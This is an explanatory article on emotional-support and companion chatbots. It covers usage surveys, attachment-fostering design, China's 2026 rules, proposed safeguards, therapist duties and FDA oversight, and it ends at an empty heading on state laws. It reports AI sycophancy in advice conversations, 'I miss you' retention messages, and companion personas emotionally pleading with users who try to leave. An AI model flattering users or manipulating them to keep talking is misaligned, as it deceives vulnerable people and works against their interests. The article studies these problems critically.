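# Emotional-support chatbots: when they should challenge users, refer them on, limit attachment or end the relationship

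## What emotional-support chatbots are, and what they might be required to do

An emotional-support chatbot is any AI system that a person uses for comfort, company or help with feelings, whatever its makers built it for. Some are companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer the user a friend, partner or confidant. The user returns day after day to the same persona, a named character with its own manner and memory. Others are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Companies sell these for writing, research and office work, but some people also talk to them about a divorce or a bad night. An attachment is a user's emotional bond with any of these chatbots. It may or may not be harmful, and people disagree about what the chatbot, its maker or the law should do about it.

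A chatbot designed as an assistant can become a companion in use. In a post about people who use Claude for emotional support, its maker, Anthropic, wrote that it did not design Claude for that purpose. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), the company found that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though users had not necessarily sought it.

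### Who uses them

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on how the pollster words the question. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that about half of American adults use no chatbot at all. The 10% therefore amounts to roughly one chatbot user in five. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the share seeking emotional support falls with age, from 20% at ages 18 to 29 to 13% at 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% above that.

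The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026, gives a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users in the US. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Amusement was one of them, and 66% of the group reported it. Only 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their mind, and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those last two shares equal about 9% and 5% of adult internet users, which is close to what Pew found. The 27% is a reasonable estimate of how many people chat with AI for something other than practical tasks, but it is a poor measure of how many rely on it for emotional support.

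British figures are also lower for frequent use. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

The numbers are higher among young people. Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn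 to AI, whether AI changes users' social lives, or whether something else explains both.

Most emotional-support use seems to happen on general-purpose assistants. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those figures cover use for any purpose. The pollsters also recruited people who used language models such as ChatGPT, so they may have missed people who talk only to a Replika. Still, ChatGPT use was about ten times as common. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports a similar pattern: 31% of regular users of language models sought personal and emotional support from them, while only a small minority used characters on companion apps. A law that covered only companion apps would miss most of the people it was meant for.

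People had downloaded companion apps more than half a billion times by 2025, and tens of millions used them each month, according to company figures reported in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. Extra features cost $10 to $20 a month, and Replika charges users who want the chatbot to act as a partner or spouse. Heavy use seems less common than headlines suggest. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, 15% logged on every day, 42% did so a few times a week, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

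### What makes a chatbot easy to attach to

Constant availability is the most obvious of the features that foster reliance on chatbots. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour and however often the user writes, whereas a friend sleeps, goes to work and eventually loses patience. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a workshop at which thirteen researchers listed such features, and several were struck by the absence of any emotional limit. Human listeners push back when someone leans on them too hard, which teaches that person something about other people's limits. A chatbot has no such limits, so leaning on it doesn't teach this.

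A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. The product around it provides memory by storing earlier messages, or notes on them, and feeding some of that text back to the model with each new message. Users feel recognized because they don't have to explain their circumstances again, such as a difficult relationship with a sister. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) argues that a system which can "get you" without an explanation deepens dependence.

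A stable persona makes the chatbot's memory seem to belong to a particular character. In the Elon group, 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality, so a fair number of people create a character even on general assistants. Cheong and colleagues cite research by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which casual users hardly cared if the chatbot's voice or tone changed, while the heaviest users wanted its voice and personality to stay the same. An update that changes the persona is therefore hardest on the most attached users.

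Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In the Elon group, 35% thought their chatbot agreed with them too much at times. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to assess Claude's replies in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. It also flagged 18% of conversations in which users pushed back, against 9% of those in which they didn't. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and that this makes it hard for the model to stay neutral when it hears one side of a story and the user resists its doubts about that side. The classifier was also a Claude model, so the exact rates deserve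 some caution.

Some companies add features mainly to bring people back. Claire Boine, a law researcher who tried Replika, told *Nature* that within two minutes of downloading the app she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" A chatbot can comfort people without sending such messages. But memory and availability also make a chatbot useful to a person with nobody to call, so any rule that weakens the bond by limiting them would make the chatbot less useful to that person. The workshop researchers faced this trade-off too. They marked only a few features as clear risks, chiefly sycophancy and human-like presentation, and some of them thought users should still be able to choose even those.

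None of these features produces strong attachment in everyone. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of the Elon group said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Missing something a lot is also much weaker than emotional dependence, an attachment that a person cannot easily reduce and that crowds out other relationships or activities. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt these users than think they help, but opinion polls cannot show whether attachment does harm.

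### Four possible requirements

Proposed requirements for emotional-support chatbots fall into four groups: challenging users, referring them to other help, limiting their attachment and ending the relationship. A requirement may be a law, a company's policy or a moral duty on the people who build the chatbots.

A chatbot might have to challenge its user, which means questioning the user's belief, plan or account of events. For example, if a woman writes that her boyfriend is "definitely gaslighting" her, the chatbot could reply that it has heard only her side and ask what he would say happened.

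An emotional-support chatbot might have to refer the user to a person or service, such as a friend or a crisis line. For example, if a man mentions that he has been thinking about suicide, the chatbot might give him a crisis number and ask who could come over tonight.

An emotional-support chatbot might have to limit attachment, by keeping a bond from forming or from growing past a certain point. For example, it might send no "I miss you" messages and remind the user every few hours that it is not human. Bills in New York and California proposed such reminders in 2025.

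Or it might have to end the relationship, wholly or in part: the app stops playing the user's husband, and tells the user so.

These requirements can conflict. A chatbot that has ended the conversation can no longer refer the user to anyone. One that has limited attachment from the start may be less able to challenge users, if people take hard remarks better from someone they trust. Referral also assumes that help is available elsewhere, but Anthropic's researchers found that some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

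### Five kinds of ending

"Ending the relationship" can mean anything from ending one conversation to withdrawing the chatbot altogether. The table sorts these cases by what the user loses and who causes the loss.

| Ending | What happens to the user | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing one conversation | The thread stops; the user can usually start another at once | The model, within limits its company sets, or the user |
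| Imposing a pause | Access stops for a night, or after a daily limit | The company, by choice or because a state requires it; users can also set their own |
| Dropping a role | The persona stays but no longer acts as, say, a romantic partner | The company, by changing the model or its instructions; the model, by declining the role |
| Removing a persona or model | The character, or the system that produced its manner, disappears | The company, or a state that bars the product |
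| Closing an account | The user loses access to the service and to whatever it stored | The company or the user |

The first of these can happen to a single user because of what that user has just written. Removing a model affects all its users on the same day, without any review of individual cases. Most known large-scale withdrawals are of this kind. The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025. Italy's data-protection regulator also barred Replika in 2023, citing the lack of age checks and the risk that children would see sexual material, though the app has since returned. Pauses can be more selective. For example, Character.AI capped use at two hours a day for under-18s while it phased out their access to open-ended chat.

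The company remains responsible when a model closes a conversation, because the company trained it to do that or gave it the means and the instructions.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with people for their own good. Philosophers call it soft when the person's choice is uninformed or involuntary, and hard when the choice is informed and voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Pulling them back is soft paternalism, because they presumably don't want to fall in the river. If they know the bridge is unsafe and want to cross anyway, holding them back is hard paternalism, which needs a much stronger justification.

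Many adults who use chatbots know they are talking to a program, so the obvious justification for soft paternalism, that users have mistaken it for a person, doesn't apply to them. Reminding them that the companion is software tells them nothing new. Jaime Banks, a communications researcher who interviewed Soulmate users as the app closed, told *Nature*, in the same article that Scientific American republished, that they knew the chatbot was not a real person but held that their feelings about the connection were real.

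Voluntariness is harder to judge. Someone who has tried to cut down and failed is not choosing freely in the ordinary sense, and a company that uses tricks to keep people talking has partly made the choice for them. But almost every close relationship is hard to leave, and if that alone made staying involuntary, soft paternalism would justify interfering in most marriages. Much of the argument over companions is about how freely a given user is choosing to continue.

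Many chatbot relationships end for reasons that are not paternalistic. A company may shut down an app because it is losing money, or a user may delete their account.

### An invented case

Ruth, a hypothetical adult, talks to a companion on an app for three hours every night. She feels less lonely than before she started, but she sees her friends less. She is not suicidal, deluded or otherwise in crisis, and she knows that the companion is software.

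Ruth seems to be an unusual user, since few people in the MIT survey logged on daily and fewer still stayed longer than an hour. Her case is hard because nothing about her calls for an emergency response, and the two changes in her life point in opposite directions. No one knows whether the companion drew her away from her friends or filled evenings she was already spending without them. If she has chosen these evenings freely, cutting them short for her own good is hard paternalism. It would be soft only if she has tried to cut down and could not, or if the app has influenced her in ways she does not know about.

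## The view that attachment should be limited for everyone

Some critics of emotional-support chatbots want to limit attachment for every user, including adults, because they worry about emotional dependence. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that a product can do harm because its makers designed it to create dependence, even if it never mentions self-harm and tells every user that it is a machine. China wrote a version of this view into national rules in 2026, while American states have mostly legislated on suicide, sexual content and children.

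### Why dependence might be a hazard in itself

Safety systems for chatbots mostly look for dangerous replies, such as those that encourage self-harm, and block them. But dependence can grow out of replies that would all pass such a check. For example, a man might talk to a kind companion chatbot every evening for a year and stop phoning his two closest friends, without any single message having caused it. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, argue that the pattern behind an overt harm may develop over weeks or months, so a system that responds only to dangerous messages misses the chance to step in early.

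This view includes adults who are well and know they are talking to a chatbot, partly because that knowledge offers little protection. Researchers at Data & Society, a nonprofit institute, wrote in Undark (2025) that most people know bots aren't human, but attachment still builds through repeated use. The features that foster attachment also reach everyone, including people who never sought a confidant. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, trace emotional reliance to training that rewards replies people perceive as warm and empathic. They think the resulting feedback loop can affect even people who use a chatbot largely for practical purposes.

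A rule for all ages also protects children who get past age checks. Chinese apps can require an ID number at registration, but Just Security reports that minors use an adult's.

The most persuasive argument is that a company has power over users who can't easily leave. It can raise the price, alter the persona, shut the app or exploit the bond directly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as a persona's plea that it exists only for the user. The paper predicts that these pleas will hold people longer the more attached they are, because an attached user has more at stake when the persona acts hurt. Whether or not that prediction holds, the more a user needs the companion, the worse the terms they will accept. A filter for dangerous content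 addresses neither these problems nor the risk of "ambiguous loss", grief over a loss with no clear ending, which De Freitas and Cohen (2025) describe in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*.

Some proponents also fear that companionship without conflict makes people less able to handle real relationships. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes experts who warn that long immersion in conflict-free conversation could have this effect. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% of whom said they would prefer to talk only to AI and not to real people. Because the survey recorded stated preferences at one moment, it can't show that chatbots weakened anyone's social skills. It also included no adults.

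Limits of this kind need not be hard paternalism. A law against guilt-tripping messages restricts the company and takes away nothing that Ruth, the contented user who spends three hours with her chatbot each evening, asked for. A ban on romantic personas or a nightly cap would override a choice she made knowingly. The argument from company power supports rules on companies' tactics much better than rules on what an informed adult may have.

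### Ben-Zion's four safeguards

Ziv Ben-Zion, a neuroscientist at the University of Haifa who studies trauma, proposed four safeguards in *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*, a one-page comment in *Nature* (July 2025). AI Nexus Daily's *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider push by clinicians and researchers for mandatory rules.

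Chatbots would have to remind users, clearly and repeatedly, that they are talking to a program. Adding a label to the screen is easy, but keeping the persona consistent with the label is harder, because a character that says it loves the user undercuts a notice shown an hour earlier.

They would also have to detect language that suggests severe anxiety, hopelessness or aggression, then pause and suggest professional help. To do this, a company needs software that reads every message, a threshold for acting, and a current list of services for each country it operates in. In CTech's interview *No one knows what's going on between me and my ChatGPT*, Ben-Zion suggests a much stricter version, in which the chatbot ends the conversation as soon as someone seeks psychological counselling and refers the person to a professional. That would shut out users who came to a chatbot because they couldn't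 afford a professional. Ben-Zion concedes in the same interview that human therapists can't match a chatbot's availability.

Chatbots would also not simulate romantic intimacy or discuss death, suicide or a metaphysical bond with the user. Replika would have to withdraw the partners and spouses it sells. Read literally, the limit would also stop a widower from talking to a chatbot about his wife's death, even though people use these products for comfort.

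Finally, companies would have to design these systems with clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human–AI interaction, and submit to regular audits. Auditors would need access to conversation records or realistic test accounts, and some power to make the company act on their findings.

Of these measures, only the ban on romance would firmly limit attachment for an adult who isn't in distress. If Ruth's companion is a friend rather than a romantic partner, she would get only reminders of something she already knows and whatever improvements the auditors secured.

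### China's Interim Measures

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. Xin describes the American approach as letting users decide how far an artificial relationship goes, except in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin writes that Chinese policy treats the user as vulnerable within the relationship and calls for protection throughout.

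The law firm City-Yuwa has published a Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 2 covers services that simulate a person's personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support, through text, image, audio or video. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and scientific research services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. The Measures allow companion services, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop them for older people.

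Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 10, which covers design, providers must be able to warn users of excessive dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. The service may not have the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. A company that rewarded its designers for making the app hard to give up would presumably break this rule even if every conversation on the app were harmless.

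Article 18 contains the provisions an ordinary user is most likely to encounter. It requires providers to give users several notices, none of which stops the session. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch the time. If they find signs of excessive dependence or addiction, they must display a pop-up or similarly prominent notice that an AI generated the content.

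Providers have stronger duties in a crisis. When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user is clearly about to self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. So that they can do this, Article 12 requires providers to collect those people's contact details when users register.

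Minors may not have virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must also build a mode for minors, with options for time limits and reality reminders, and let guardians block particular characters and receive safety alerts.

Under Article 19, a provider must end the service promptly when a user asks to exit by button, voice or keyword, and may not prolong the conversation to stop the user from leaving. This rule is directly relevant to the pleas described in the audit of companion platforms.

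If the provider is the one leaving, Article 20 requires it to tell users in advance, or to publish an announcement promptly if it can't. The article sets no minimum notice period, so a day's notice would seem to comply. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, so they can at least keep the conversations.

Providers must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial regulator when they launch a service, add human-like features, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must also do so when new technology changes the service substantially, or when security risks could affect national security or the public interest. App stores must check for these assessments and take action against apps that break the rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), fines run from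 about $1,500 to $15,000 for refusing to correct a violation or for serious cases, and up to about $30,000 where users' life or health is harmed. Such a fine would be trivial for ByteDance, whose assistant Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which a large company would take seriously.

If Ruth spent three hours in an evening talking to her companion, she would see one reminder about the time and perhaps a notice that the companion is software. She could ignore both. If the Measures help her, they do so mainly through Articles 8 and 10, by changing what the company builds.

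### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December and took comments until 25 January. The final text is stricter than the draft for minors and in most respects more lenient for adults.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any human-like service that interacts emotionally with people | Only continuing emotional interaction, with a list of exempt services |
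| Inducing dependence | Not allowed as a design goal | Not allowed as a service goal, and on the list of forbidden activities |
| Assessing dependence | Provider assesses users' emotions and degree of dependence | No express duty to assess; provider warns users when it finds signs of excessive dependence |
| Two hours of use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
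| Explicit suicide or self-harm crisis | A human takes over the conversation | Provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, with or without consent |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Serious safety risk | Provider restricts, suspends or ends service to the user at risk | Provider restricts or suspends a service that is itself unsafe |
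| Content of safety assessment | Compliance with Articles 8 to 20, which included the dependence duties | Eight headings, none of them dependence |
| Fines | None specified | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Some of the deletions look wise. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) relays legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Cutting off users because they are at risk could do the same.

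Dropping the duty to assess dependence is harder to judge. It spares adults from having a system continuously rate their emotional state. But providers now have to warn users only if they find signs of dependence, so a company that doesn't check will rarely have to warn anyone. Article 10 still requires providers to be able to give these warnings, and Article 13 still requires them to identify safety risks, so they can't ignore dependence entirely, but it is unclear how hard they must look for it.

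### Where the line is hard to draw

The Measures apply to services that offer "continuing emotional interaction", but they don't define the term. The exemptions don't clarify it much. A work assistant, for example, is exempt only if it doesn't offer continuing emotional interaction. Wu (2026), in *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰*, reports an interpretation by the accounting firm PwC under which the product's name matters less than whether users regard the AI as nearly human and could come to depend on it. On that interpretation, the same assistant could count as a companion for one customer and a spreadsheet tool for another.

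The companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao removed user-built personas around the time the Measures took effect but, as Just Security observes, left general-purpose features untouched. This distinction is easy to apply, but it may be the wrong one. In the American surveys, far more people used general-purpose assistants than companion apps. If Chinese users behave similarly, much of the attachment the regulators had in mind will continue on products that the companies regard as exempt.

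The central prohibition is itself ambiguous. Latham & Watkins translate it as catering excessively to users, inducing dependence "and" damaging real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) quotes the Chinese phrase, which lists the three items with no conjunction. The difference would matter a lot in Ruth's case. If a regulator must establish all three, it has to show that the companion damaged her friendships, and nobody knows whether it did. If any one is enough, the company could be in breach for inducing dependence in someone whose friendships are fine.

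The safety assessment won't resolve such cases because, as Just Security points out, it has no separate item for dependence. It covers hours of use, users' ages and the handling of crises. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, since a person who chats for three hours but could easily stop tomorrow is less dependent than one who chats for twenty minutes and has tried and failed five times to stop.

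Even with perfect records, people would disagree about what counts as dependence. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years, asking it about the weather and what to wear, and thanking it. If daily habit and affection are signs of dependence, Chen shows both. If dependence means that she can't cut down and that the speaker crowds out other people, nothing in the account suggests it, and her daughter, who gave her the speaker, is plainly still around. The provider would see Chen's daily use and thanks, but not that her daughter is in her life.

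### Whether measurement can cure the vagueness

Defenders of the Measures can reply that many good laws begin with vague terms and become precise through guidance. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's rules on generative AI made broad demands, and months later a standards committee, TC260, specified how companies should test for compliance. The same committee called for an accompanying standard on human-like AI while the Measures were still a draft. But at the end of July 2026, Economic Information Daily was still quoting a standards official on the need to develop supporting standards, so companies had to comply before the standards that would clarify the terms were ready.

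Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposes calling a dialogue an emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotion, the result affects its output, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". The test usefully depends on behaviour, so it would cover a general assistant when it starts acting as a confidant. But it may cover too much. A modern language model picks up a user's mood from the text and adjusts its reply without a separate emotion detector, so almost any sympathetic answer to an upset person could qualify. The test also has no criteria for how long an interaction must last to count as continuing, or for when it has become dependence.

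Dong and Wang (2026), law scholars at Xiamen University, suggest a general definition backed by a list of examples, and risk tests in advance. Researchers at TU Dresden (2025) likewise want mandatory risk assessments before products reach the market. Dong and Wang would also consider a person's mental state when deciding who needs special protection. That would make the rules more precise, but it would move away from limits for everyone and require someone to find out each user's mental state.

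Ben-Zion and colleagues built SHIELD, a second language model that checks an exchange and adds a warning if it detects any of five problems, including over-attachment and encouragement of social isolation. They ran 100 synthetic prompts through five models from 2025. One author with experience as a psychotherapist judged the 498 usable conversations and marked 64 as inappropriate. SHIELD caught 38 of these (59%) and wrongly flagged about 5% of the acceptable ones.

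In this test, nearly two in three warnings were correct. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer bad replies than prompts partly written to provoke them. If one reply in a hundred were bad, about nine in ten warnings would be wrong at the same error rates, and users would soon ignore them. The researchers suggest that a regulator could require a system to halve inappropriate content while preserving 90% of appropriate content. SHIELD would fail that standard on one of the five models, Google's small Gemma 3 1B, where it preserved 84%.

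A better classifier could fix the error rates, but it would still measure what the chatbot writes, not whether anyone has become dependent on it. SHIELD's category of over-attachment covers replies in which the chatbot claims real feelings, encourages dependency or presents itself as irreplaceable, and the test used single exchanges with no real users. Measuring replies is useful for enforcing a ban on inducing dependence, because a regulator can check whether a product writes such things. The researchers acknowledge that society has no consensus on proper boundaries for AI companions, and that their own team was mostly male, European and trained in psychiatry or neuroscience.

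*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), an interview in which Xin supports the Measures, calls for turning their principles into design requirements that auditors can check. Regulators could do this without anyone diagnosing individual users, reading Ruth's conversations or judging how she spends her evenings. A company could ask a sample of willing users every few months whether they had tried and failed to use the chatbot less, and whether they were seeing less of other people. It could give half of them, chosen at random, a version without "I miss you" messages and compare the answers. If that version led to less dependence and gave just as much comfort, the case for requiring it would be strong.

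The results would be harder to judge if a version of the chatbot reduced dependence but left some users lonelier. Measurements can't determine how much loneliness is worth accepting to prevent one case of dependence. A regulator that set a single limit for everyone would be making that decision for adults who might have chosen differently.

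## The view that a chatbot should meet a therapist's duties

A psychologist who listens to someone's despair every week has duties to that person and can lose a licence for neglecting them, but a company whose chatbot does the same listening owes its users far less. Some clinicians and researchers think anyone providing this support should have the same duties, whatever the company calls its product and however attached the user has become.

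According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), companies did not build general-purpose assistants to deliver mental health care, or wellness apps to treat disorders, but people often use them for these purposes. The association, the main professional body for US psychologists, wants standards for each kind of product "regardless of intent".

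On this view, a chatbot can owe a therapist's duties without being a therapist. *Termination and Abandonment* (Barnett and Coffman, 2015) traces those duties to a fiduciary relationship, in which the client trusts the professional to act in the client's interest, and that trust gives the professional an opportunity for undue influence. A company that stores two years of a user's confidences and controls what the chatbot says next has a similar opportunity. Such a company differs from bartenders and hairdressers, who also comfort people but aren't expected to be licensed as therapists, because it keeps transcripts and can change overnight how the closest confidant of thousands of users behaves.

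### What a therapist owes a client

The association's ethics code sets out its members' duties, and licensing boards can adopt it. The right-hand column of the table gives rough equivalents for software.

| Duty | What the code asks of a psychologist | What it might ask of a chatbot's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Examine people adequately before giving an opinion on their psychological state | Give the chatbot enough of the user's history to judge from, or have it decline to judge |
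| Competence | Work only within one's training and experience | Test the chatbot on the problems users actually bring to it |
| Confidentiality | Explain the limits of privacy at the outset; disclose without consent only where the law requires or permits it | Tell users who can read their conversations, and don't sell them |
| Boundaries | Avoid a second role that could impair judgement or exploit the client; never have sex with a client | Don't let one persona be both counsellor and lover, or counsellor and salesperson |
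| Referral | Direct people elsewhere when their needs exceed one's competence | Keep a current list of services where the user lives |
| Ending | Plan for interruptions, prepare the client and suggest alternatives | Give notice, and help users find something else |

Some companion apps would break these rules from the start. A Replika chatbot that plays a user's spouse and also counsels them through depression has the kind of double role that psychologists must avoid.

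Standard 10.10 requires a psychologist to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, "is not likely to benefit, or is being harmed by continued service". Before ending therapy, the psychologist must provide "pretermination counseling" and suggest other providers as appropriate, unless the client or whoever is paying makes that impossible. A psychologist may stop at once if a client threatens them.

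Barnett and Coffman explain that therapists have no duty to treat anyone indefinitely, and that courts have let clinicians end treatment over a patient's objection when continuing would not serve the patient. But a therapist may not abandon a client, for instance by dropping someone abruptly because they can no longer pay. In *Capps v. Valk* (1962), a Kansas court held that a health professional could be liable for leaving a patient without "notice and opportunity to procure the services of another". A therapist can also abandon a client while treatment continues, by being unreachable in a crisis and arranging no cover.

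Ending therapy is termination if the therapist prepares the client for it and abandonment if not, whether or not the client wanted to stop. By that standard, a company that removes a persona overnight has abandoned its users, even if it had a good reason.

A therapist who ends therapy against a client's wishes has examined the client and judged that the treatment isn't helping, and the client can still see someone else. Although this can look like hard paternalism, it differs from a company's decision to withdraw a companion from everyone, which is made without examining any user and may leave users with no equivalent persona elsewhere.

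The American Psychological Association's draft revision of its code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would require psychologists to stop when clients "may be harmed", where the present wording is "is being harmed". If a psychologist were keeping Ruth company for three hours a night, the visits could probably continue under the present wording, since nobody can show that they harm her, but they might have to stop under the draft. Under the draft, psychologists who help create technologies, including conversational AI, should also make reasonable efforts to keep them within the code's core principles, but this is one of the code's unenforceable ideals. The programme for the association's August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still described the revision as a draft.

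### What the professional bodies recommend

In its advisory on chatbots, the association says people should not use them in place of a qualified professional, though a chatbot may support therapy already under way. Like Ben-Zion, the association wants developers to remind users that they are talking to an AI, interrupt harmful conversations and work with clinicians. It also wants them to prevent dependence by having the chatbot suggest breaks, making it less human-like and limiting its memory, so that users don't come to feel they are in a continuous relationship.

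The last recommendation conflicts with the duty to assess. The same advisory lists understanding the user's history among the essential abilities that chatbots have not been shown to have. A therapist who forgot each client between sessions would form fewer bonds, but would also fail to notice when a client sounded worse each week.

The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, has made similar demands of Congress. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, its chief executive, John Whyte, asks lawmakers to ban chatbots that pose as licensed clinicians, require crisis referral in any chatbot people use for mental health support, and give users' data the same privacy protections as clinical data. Companies would have to report serious incidents and keep monitoring their products after launch. Whyte also says that a chatbot should not diagnose,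 or even suggest, conditions such as depression, and that any tool which does diagnose or treat should go through medical-device review. Barring chatbots from suggesting a condition could backfire, because someone who asks whether three months of sleeplessness and crying sounds like depression may need to hear that it might be, and that a doctor can help.

Neither body can bind a software company, but developers could voluntarily adopt a checklist such as the one in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 43 studies. Its eight guidelines include transparency, boundaries and crisis safeguards, but none is devoted to ending the relationship. The guidelines are also in tension, since the one on boundaries warns of excessive attachment while others recommend humour, personal conversation and a human-like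 tone, partly to keep users engaged. When the researchers applied the checklist to Woebot, a mental health chatbot, they found that it warned users it was unsuitable for crises but published no figures on how accurately it detected worrying language. Woebot scored well on transparency even though important information was hard to find in its materials, so an auditor who only ticked boxes could pass a product whose users never see the warnings.

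Psychologists are less opposed to chatbots than the official advice might suggest. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) summarises the APA's April 2026 survey, in which 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. Among psychologists whose patients already used chatbots for company or mental health, 41% said these patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 36% reported patients becoming dependent. These percentages don't measure how common either outcome is among patients, because they are shares of psychologists. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and they were describing people who had already reached a professional.

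### Medical-device rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. Whether it reviews a chatbot depends heavily on what the maker says the product is for. According to the association's advisory, wellness apps that make no medical claims are not regulated as devices, even when they address stress or emotional wellbeing. A company that tests its chatbot and claims it treats depression therefore faces regulation that a rival can avoid by marketing a very similar chatbot as a friend.

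No generative AI product for a mental health condition had FDA authorisation in September 2026. Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of 1,614 authorisations for AI devices and found no such product (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*). The FDA has cleared some narrower prescription software that is not conversational AI, such as Motivista, a treatment for certain symptoms of schizophrenia.

FDA advisers discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general, asking how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper grades risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A chatbot that treats suicidal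 people at night with no clinician watching would rank high on both. But the Chamber, a business lobby, also wants the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, which would exempt most companion chatbots from this grading. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments. A discussion paper imposes no duties, so the distinction between treatment and wellness still applies for now.

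### State laws on AI therapy

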